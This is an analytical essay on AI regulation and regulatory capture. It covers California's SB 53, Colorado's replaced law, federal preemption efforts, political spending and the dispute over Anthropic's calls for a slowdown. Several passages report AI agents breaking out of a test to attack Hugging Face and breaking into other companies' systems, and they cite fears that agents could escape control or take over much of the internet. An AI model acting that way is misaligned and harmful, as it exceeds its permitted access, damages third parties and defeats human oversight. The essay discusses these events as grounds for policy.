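Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

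Newsom's reasons for the veto supported a law that covered more companies, whereas the companies that wanted the veto were trying to avoid new duties. Someone alleging capture could call his reasons a pretext, but he might sincerely have thought the bill had the wrong target, and he signed three other AI bills the same month.

### The California working group

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he would seek advice from outside experts. Three people led the resulting working group: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her new AI startup, World Labs, had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against the bill. Someone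 concerned about regulatory capture would have expected the group to advise against regulation.

The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and finished in June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended new duties for developers without endorsing any particular bill. They wanted developers to disclose how they obtain training data, what safety and security measures they take, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. They also favored protection for whistleblowers and independent testers, and a system for reporting accidents to the government.

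The group thought governments should use evidence from experiments, simulations and the history of other industries, as well as harms that have already occurred, because waiting for a catastrophe would do too much damage. This answered a common objection to AI rules, that the worst harms have not happened yet. One of its precedents was tobacco. Cigarette companies publicly cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer that their own research had found, and governments without that research acted late. The group's remedy for this kind of information capture was to make companies disclose what they know and let outsiders check it.

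The working group took a different lesson from the internet than Ira Magaziner, who in 1997 had considered a wrong rule riskier than no rule. It emphasized that the internet's early designers had given security a low priority, and that fixing this later was difficult and expensive. Both lessons have some truth. A government can reduce the conflict between them by starting with rules that produce information, such as disclosure requirements, because these are easier to reverse than a licensing system and make later rules better informed.

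The group compared thresholds based on a company's size, a model's training cost, its test results and its effects in use. It advised against relying on company size alone, since a small company can build a powerful model. It considered computing power the best measure of training cost, because developers know the amount before they release a model, but recommended combining it with other measures. Test results and effects in use track risk more closely but are harder to measure.

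### SB 53 and its two thresholds

Wiener used much of this advice in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It adds duties for those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Duty under SB 53 | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
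|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information about each new model | Yes | Yes, with a summary of its catastrophic risks |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The claim that SB 53 burdens small firms is weak. The computing threshold exempts nearly every small company, because training a model that large cost roughly $140 million on 2023 chips. A startup that has raised enough money to train one such model but sells little would fall below the revenue threshold and avoid the extra duties. If those duties cost $2 million a year, as in the earlier example of a fixed compliance cost, they would take at most 0.4% of the revenue of any company subject to them.

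This protection also lets a small company build a dangerous model without writing a safety framework. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, a growing number of dangerous models may fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. From 2027, California's technology department has to advise lawmakers every year on whether to change the definitions.

Anthropic endorsed the bill, as did the youth group Encode and other groups worried about AI risks. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed it. One of their objections was that it focused on large developers and left out others whose models might be just as dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of the charge that it would crush startups. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements. After he signed the bill, both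 OpenAI and Meta responded favorably.

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It creates no new liability for disasters and does not require developers to have a way to shut their models down. The largest developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the main change for them was that they could now be fined for violating them. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53 and gained little advantage over its main rivals, which had already done most of the same work.

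### Colorado's law and its task force

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, regulated "high-risk" AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about people in areas such as jobs, education and health care. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) summarizes the duties. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or effects caused by an AI system. Companies that used the systems had to manage the risks, assess them every year and review how the systems were working.

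This law affected far more companies than California's did, since a hospital or a regional bank can use a high-risk system without developing any AI. It exempted many users with fewer than 50 employees from the most demanding duties, but a company with 60 employees might have had to pay for its first impact assessment.

Polis signed the bill with reservations. He told lawmakers in a letter that its complex compliance system could discourage innovation and competition, and that it covered discriminatory results regardless of intent. He preferred a national law to different rules in each state, and asked the legislature to revise the law before it took effect in February 2026.

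The legislature asked an Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force to suggest changes to the law. Its 26 members included lawmakers, company representatives, consumer and civil rights advocates, and academics. Two of the law's sponsors, Representative Brianna Titone and Senator Robert Rodriguez, led it. This arrangement made industry capture harder, because companies had to argue with people who knew the subject and disagreed with them.

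It also made agreement harder. In its report of February 2025, the task force found consensus only on a few minor changes. Members thought they could agree, given more time, on a clearer list of the decisions the law covered and on what information developers had to share. They remained firmly divided on:

- whether to keep the duty of reasonable care;
- how many small businesses to exempt;
- whether companies should get a chance to fix a violation before the state penalized them;
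- how far companies could withhold information as trade secrets;
- whether people could appeal a decision to a human.

These questions largely determined what the law would cost and whom it would protect, so the task force had in effect returned the main dispute to the legislature. A bill to revise the law failed that May, and in August lawmakers delayed the start date to June 30, 2026. The delay helped the law's opponents because they no longer had to win the argument if the stalemate continued.

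### How Colorado replaced the law

Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), the new law replaces the broad program of risk assessment with notice and remedies. From January 1, 2027, a company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence a decision about matters such as their job application, loan or insurance. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role in it. People can ask the company to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

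Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement* notes that the new law excludes spell-checkers, advertising tools and most chatbots, which will spare many companies the cost of working out whether it applies to them. But lawmakers dropped the small-business exemption. A five-person lender that uses an automated credit score now has duties it might have been exempt from under the old law, though they are lighter than the old law's duties.

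The change moved policy towards what industry wanted, a few weeks after xAI and the Justice Department challenged the old law in court. But it is a doubtful case of capture. Polis had asked for changes two years before the lawsuit, and Rodriguez, who sponsored both versions, conceded that the first was "pretty aggressive", as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported. Coloradans also kept some protections, such as a rejected applicant's ability to ask for an explanation. The more serious loss is that companies no longer have to look for discrimination in advance, since an applicant cannot see that a system rejects one group far more often than another.

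### The executive order of December 2025

After Congress had failed more than once to suspend state AI laws, President Trump turned to his own powers. In an order of December 11, 2025, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and that this is especially hard on startups. He singled out Colorado's law, which he said might force models to give false answers. Trump told officials to:

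- set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws;
- publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days;
- deny some federal broadband money to the states on that list;
- consider whether federal communications and consumer protection rules could override state laws;
- draft a bill for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

The bill was to leave in place state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, and states' rules on their own use of AI.

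The figure of 50 referred to what could happen in the future. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported in January 2026 that only a handful of states, including Colorado, California, Utah and Texas, had set rules for AI companies. Most bills in other legislatures dealt with narrower problems, such as fake images or chatbots that people might mistake for humans. Trump also did not distinguish laws that mostly exempt small companies, such as SB 53, from laws that don't.

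Complying with several sets of rules can still be expensive, depending on how much they differ. Suppose ten states each pass a law, and complying with any one of them alone would cost a startup $50,000. If none of the work for one state is useful in another, the startup pays $500,000. If 90% of it carries over, the startup pays $50,000 for the first state and $5,000 for each of the other nine, or $95,000 in total. States could therefore remove most of the cost without a federal law by copying each other's definitions and forms.

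### What the litigation task force did

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026. The Department of Justice's memo to staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflicted with Trump's policy. Its members, all Justice Department officials, had to consult several White House advisers about which laws to challenge. One of these advisers was David Sacks, the special adviser on AI and a Silicon Valley venture capitalist.

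The department's two most prominent interventions both supported xAI. The company sued Colorado on April 9, arguing that the state's 2024 law violated its right to free speech and regulated conduct outside the state. The department joined the suit on April 24. According to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*, the department argued that the law violated constitutional equal protection because it required companies to guard against unintended discrimination but allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the department's civil rights division, said that state laws could not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

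The department's lawyers also said that Colorado's requirements would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups" (Prentzel, *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). But Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that their complaint did not discuss the law's effects on other states, which had been Trump's main economic argument. The department's announcement did not mention the task force either, so it is unclear how much of the work the task force did. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI and then replaced it, so the administration got rid of a law it disliked without a court ruling that the law was unconstitutional.

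Minnesota banned companies from offering software that turns ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude images. The law carries penalties of up to $500,000, and only one legislator voted against it. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. The company argued that the ban covered too much lawful expression and could make a platform liable even if it did not know what a user was doing.

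On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement in the Minnesota case. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law. The department argued that the law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Minnesota said it had passed the law partly to fight AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Trump had exempted state child safety laws from the bill he wanted Congress to pass, but his order did not exempt them from the department's lawsuits.

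On September 4, the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional. On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continued, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). This was a temporary victory for xAI and for the department's general position.

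Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, created a Super Intelligence Task Force within the Justice Department on October 13, and the department announced it on November 5. The new group absorbed the earlier task force, taking over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Its job is much wider and includes challenging state laws, coordinating criminal cases against people who misuse AI, and serving as the department's main contact with the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

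Prosecutors should notify the new task force, if it asks, before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle. National Law Review notes that this lets companies' lawyers make their case to the task force as well as to the local prosecutor below it. Blanche's memo says the process should not slow cases down, and prosecutors can skip it in an emergency. Publishing a log of companies' contacts with the task force would make improper pressure easier to detect.

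### A single national rule, or no rule

Preemption is easiest to defend as a cure for overregulation when it applies to rules about how developers build models. A company normally sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can set policy for people who can't vote there. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* cites airlines and new-car emissions as older examples of Congress limiting state rules to keep national ones uniform. A national rule would also save small companies the cost of keeping up with laws from dozens of legislatures.

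Opponents see corrosive capture, because the administration is attacking state rules before any federal rule exists to replace them. Federal banking agencies did something similar before the financial crisis, when they exempted lenders from state mortgage laws. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for mandatory safety tests and public reports of AI incidents, and a promise not to override state laws. They also wanted the people in charge of AI safety to be independent of commercial incentives, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI* that without Congress, the president has no "free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws.

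The airline example complicates both arguments. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airline fares and routes while phasing out federal control of them, deliberately leaving both unregulated. This helped competition because the old controls had protected incumbents. But Congress kept federal safety regulation of aircraft. Preemption without a replacement can therefore be good policy where state rules would mainly restrict competition, but poor policy where they protect people from harm that no federal agency is preventing.

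By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the charge of capture is plausible but unproven. Policy moved towards what much of the industry wanted, and a venture capitalist helped choose the targets. But the administration had its own ideological reasons for attacking Colorado's law, and it asked Congress for a national standard, though a light one. Congress could settle much of the dispute by preempting state laws only once a federal standard takes effect, and only on the subjects that standard covers. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would also combine new federal duties with limits on state law.

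### The political committees

Companies and investors have also tried to influence who sits in Congress. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, wants a national framework instead of state rules, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Meta started its own committee, partly to oppose state regulation. On the other side, two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who favor stricter oversight.

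The table takes its fundraising figures, which predate the election, from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and its results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic (half the money) |
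| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many were in safe seats and would have won anyway. The clearest contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He blamed AI "oligarchs", but Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so the network that spent more lost.

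In November Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 law, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Leading the Future's allies lost a Senate race in South Carolina, where two committees had spent $4.8 million backing the Republican, Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

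The results are poor evidence of how voters view preemption. The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes the Republican losses largely to the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both AI networks largely stayed out of the general election after fighting over the primaries. Some of the advertising did not mention AI. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements praised a Texas Republican as a Trump conservative and referred only to investment in American technology.

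Such spending may influence lawmakers it never targets more than those it does. A member of Congress who watched $8 million go into defeating Bores may decide that defending a state's right to regulate AI isn't worth a similar fight, and nobody could tell this from an honest change of mind. Public First's money could put similar pressure on a member who sincerely prefers one national rule. If the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, votes on preemption, the vote will better indicate what both networks achieved.

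## The 2026 dispute over AI companies that ask for regulation

Anthropic, which provided half the money for the Public First political network, has asked Congress to regulate AI since 2023. Critics think it warns about AI to get rules that would hold back its rivals. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked the government to let competing companies discuss slowing down together.

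### David Sacks's accusation

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post prompted the attack, found it "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

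Sacks's theory combines four claims:

1. The leading companies want binding rules.
2. Those rules would burden their rivals more than themselves.
3. The companies want the rules for that reason, and not because they fear AI.
4. Their campaign has changed policy.

Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them use Anthropic's models.

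The exemption is good evidence against the second claim, although Amodei slightly overstated it, since a small company that trains a very large model still has some duties. His point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could easily want more startups to buy its models and fewer to build competing ones. Sacks's claim about the states was also exaggerated. Colorado passed a law much broader than California's SB 53 more than a year before Anthropic endorsed that bill.

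Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. He said a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though large chains can meet food safety rules more easily.

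An AI developer costs much more to start than a restaurant, but this helps Kahn's case in one respect. If a company spends $140 million training a model, a further $2 million on compliance raises its costs by only 1.4%. Computing power is a far bigger barrier to entry. A long wait for approval could do more damage than the compliance spending, because a startup has to pay its staff while it has nothing to sell.

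### The call for a slowdown and an antitrust waiver

The companies' requests became more demanding in 2026. In June Amodei called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That month OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation, which Khan (2026) reviewed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Three years after Altman proposed a licensing agency, at least some leading companies clearly wanted binding rules.

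Amodei went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. And in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed that:

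- outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development;
- democratic governments seek similar limits with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. An agreement on pace was legally harder because competitors that jointly delay or limit their products normally violate antitrust law. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", The Indian Express reported.

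OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for the talks it was already having with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He and Amodei may both have been right, because they were discussing different things. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a general slowdown. Federal agencies said in 2014 that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

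FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson attacked the request on September 15. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Other current and former antitrust officials were also skeptical, but Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited the companies to bring him specific concerns. Most experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and favored clearer guidance.

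The companies' legal worry is still reasonable. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not plan to challenge a particular arrangement, but customers can still sue. The scope of the request is also uncertain. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies seeking a broad one.

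### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Ferguson's suspicion makes economic sense. If a few AI companies agree to slow down, others can overtake them, so a cartel would want regulation that also restrained everyone else. But someone who sincerely feared AI would want the same thing, because a slowdown does little for safety if other companies ignore it. The combination that alarmed Ferguson is therefore consistent with either motive.

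The effect on rivals depends on which companies the limit covers. Suppose a smaller developer is four months behind the leader, roughly how far Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says the best open models trail. If a rule halves only the leader's speed, the follower catches up in eight months. If the rule halves both companies' speed, the follower never catches up and needs eight months instead of four to reach the leader's present level.

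Amodei's own statements support both sides of the dispute. In August he said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow leading companies and help smaller competitors. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that no leader would fall behind another that refused to slow down. But a plan that preserves every leader's advantage does not help smaller companies catch up. A limit that applied only above a high level of capability would fit his August statement better, if companies below that level could keep advancing until they reached it.

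### Smaller rivals and open models

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called Amodei's plan the latest attempt by "Silicon Valley incumbents" to shape regulation. He objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". According to *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026), he accepted that the risks were real but wanted the public and governments to decide what to do, in consultation with industry.

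This objection is mainly about who would make the rules, and it is persuasive. A group of leading companies could define safety as what they already do, much as AT&T once defined safe telephones as those it supplied. Cohere has a commercial interest too, since it competes with the companies that wanted the waiver, but Gomez's remedy would not exempt Cohere from regulation. Officials could attend the companies' discussions, invite smaller developers and publish the minutes, which would address much of his complaint without banning the discussions.

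Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can run it, modify it or remove its safeguards. Ball (2025) explains in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that they generally can't monitor how people use their models or guarantee that safeguards stay in place. A rule that required either would amount to a ban on open models, even if it involved little paperwork. The newsletter AI Central adds that these developers often lack the internal safety teams and auditors that leading companies already pay for. It warns that Congress could turn the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 into law, which would require everyone to match the companies that signed it.

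Amodei said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" and also address their particular risks. This is difficult because open release creates both the competition and some of the danger. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. As a compromise, regulators could follow the example of the telephone registration program. They could test what an open model can do once someone has removed its safeguards, and restrict it only if the result is dangerous. Most open models would pass easily, while a ban on open release would exclude them all.

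### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18 under the Sherman Act, the 1890 US law against agreements that restrain trade. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

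A slowdown could hurt subscribers, who would pay for models that improved more slowly, but an agreement would be hard to prove. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused the regional companies created by AT&T's break-up of agreeing not to compete with one another. The Supreme Court held that similar behavior was not enough without facts suggesting an agreement. Several chief executives who praised the same idea in public may only have been reacting to the same events. Altman's quick public support suggests an agreement more strongly, but supporting outside evaluators is not a promise to delay a product.

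The companies are also free to lobby together. In a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against trucks, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint efforts to influence legislation, even when the aim is to hurt competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore lawfully ask Congress to impose a slowdown, but they would risk violating antitrust law if they arranged one themselves. If the lawsuit gets far enough for the subscribers to demand internal documents, those could reveal far more about the companies' motives than the public statements do.

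### Who would gain from Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already under discussion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). If Anthropic mainly wanted to keep rivals out, it would probably have asked for strict and expensive requirements. Three provisions suggest that the bill would benefit a different group.

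Under the bill, evaluators of AI models would not need a government licence. That would make audits easier to find and probably cheaper, which would help small developers most. It would also let any developer choose a lenient evaluator, which would benefit Anthropic and its largest rivals too but harm the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reported that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives an evaluator a strong reason to keep its client happy.

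Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June Amodei had wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models, which this requirement would have made difficult. Companies with the most capable models are the most likely to gain, because officials are most likely to want to block those models. Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to want a court involved, because in June the government had restricted foreign access to its models without publishing the evidence. But the requirement puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a drug company has to prove its case to the FDA. A new competitor would find it much easier to enter the market under this system than under one that required a licence.

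The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Small developers might save money by following one set of rules, but laws such as SB 53 place their heaviest duties on large companies, which would gain most if Congress replaced those duties with lighter ones. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The company had opposed the 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws because it offered no federal rules in return, so the company's support for preemption as part of a federal law was at least consistent.

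These provisions look more like corrosive capture than an attempt to build a barrier to entry. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use safety techniques and evaluations to influence the law and avoid outside oversight. A modest federal bill could serve the same purpose if it displaced a stricter one. A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic wrote a bill it thought a Republican Congress might pass. In November, Amodei outlined a stronger proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with mandatory audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. The backlash may have influenced him. Whether smaller developers would be free to catch up depends on the details of the proposal.

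### Capture by someone other than AI companies

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf warned in a 2025 paper, *AI safety and regulatory capture*, that AI companies could turn safety regulation to their own advantage. The risk is serious because the companies have much of the expertise and many of the worst predicted harms have not happened, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a rule is necessary or just helps the companies. Dean Ball, who later advised the White House, thinks people worry too much about this kind of capture and too little about other interest groups. He notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors.

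AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, financial advisers and media companies, many of whom have powerful lobbies. A single AI regulator would give them one place to seek protection. Ball's example is a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. Such a rule could make a cheap AI service as expensive as the lawyer it might replace. This follows from Stigler's account of occupational licensing, and it means that professions could capture a regulator even if it resisted AI companies. But some reviews protect patients and clients, so officials would have to judge whether each one prevented enough mistakes to justify its cost. Professions can also lobby legislatures and existing licensing boards, so avoiding a central AI regulator would not remove their influence.

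Ball's alternative would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private regulators that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. An AI developer can choose one of them, follow its standards and accept an audit every year.
3. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model can't sue the developer, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
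4. If a private regulator does its job badly, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits.

Competition between regulators is supposed to keep costs down and encourage better methods. But because developers choose their regulator, it also gives regulators a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose which agencies would rate their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. Ball's main safeguard is that careful companies will avoid a lax regulator, because all its clients would lose their protection from lawsuits if its licence were revoked. But if one regulator had certified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, officials might hesitate to revoke its licence because doing so would expose all three to lawsuits at once.

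Ball also expects private regulators to hire people from AI companies. He suggests making these hires sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards and capping the proportion of staff from industry. These measures would reduce conflicts of interest but, as with the UK institute's staff, would do less to change an outlook shared with the industry. Protection from lawsuits would benefit large developers most because, as Ball observes, victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. Joining would be voluntary, but a startup might have to join if customers insisted on certified models.

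Some critics of Anthropic would rather rely on lawsuits than on a regulator. Townhall argues that an audit costs a small company as much as a large one, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also prefers long-standing general law to new technology laws, which he thinks entrench incumbents. But Ball points out that courts might almost always find an open-weight developer at fault, because a closed model could have had stronger safeguards. Relying on liability could therefore hurt the open models that Townhall wants to protect.

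### Telling a sincere warning from self-interest

Anthropic could profit from regulation, as Yandle's bootleggers did, and still be right that AI could escape control. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, signed a statement in July asking the government to help build tools for slowing AI down if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Because the signers work for competing companies, it is unlikely that one company invented the concern to hurt the others. The statement is weaker evidence against a motive they all share, since many employees own stock in companies that would benefit if newcomers stayed out.

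AI companies have also opposed rules that they should welcome under a theory of entry barriers. OpenAI fought SB 1047, California's stricter 2024 bill. According to the AI Now Institute, Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this. Either position can be attributed to self-interest, since support can be called an attack on rivals and opposition an attempt to avoid costs. The theory is testable only if it predicts which rules a company will support. A company seeking protection should favor high fixed costs, oppose exemptions for small competitors and try to exempt its own existing products.

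On this test, Anthropic's support for the SB 53 exemption and its fairly weak draft bill both count against the charge that it wanted to keep small rivals out. The draft gives more support to the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic prefers rules it can easily comply with. Anthropic's private documents would be better evidence than either. Sacks's third claim would become much more convincing if they showed that executives estimated the danger differently in private than in public, or calculated how many competitors a rule would eliminate, but nobody has published such documents.

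Another sign is whether a company makes sacrifices that its rivals don't have to make. Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. These are real sacrifices for a company in a close race. However, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Karpf also notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when it first called for a slowdown, so a reputation for caution may have been valuable.

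Sacks's fourth claim has the least support. Congress has not passed the rules Anthropic asked for, and the administration's antitrust officials have been openly skeptical of an exemption. Anthropic's sincerity would be better tested if it fell behind a competitor and still supported a speed limit that kept it behind.

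## The Super Intelligence Force, set up in October 2026

In its first two months, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report accidents to the government, commissioned a study of AI's risks, and agreed on deadlines for six companies to hire outside auditors. The companies had promised the audits in a September agreement with President Trump.

### The White House Accord

Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House on September 29, 2026, after reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. Six guests signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him: Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*,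 Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. Both companies build AI models and rent out the computers that other developers depend on, so the accord leaves out an important part of the industry.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and keep models from breaking into computer systems.
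2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports from inside and outside the company and makes sure that managers act on them.

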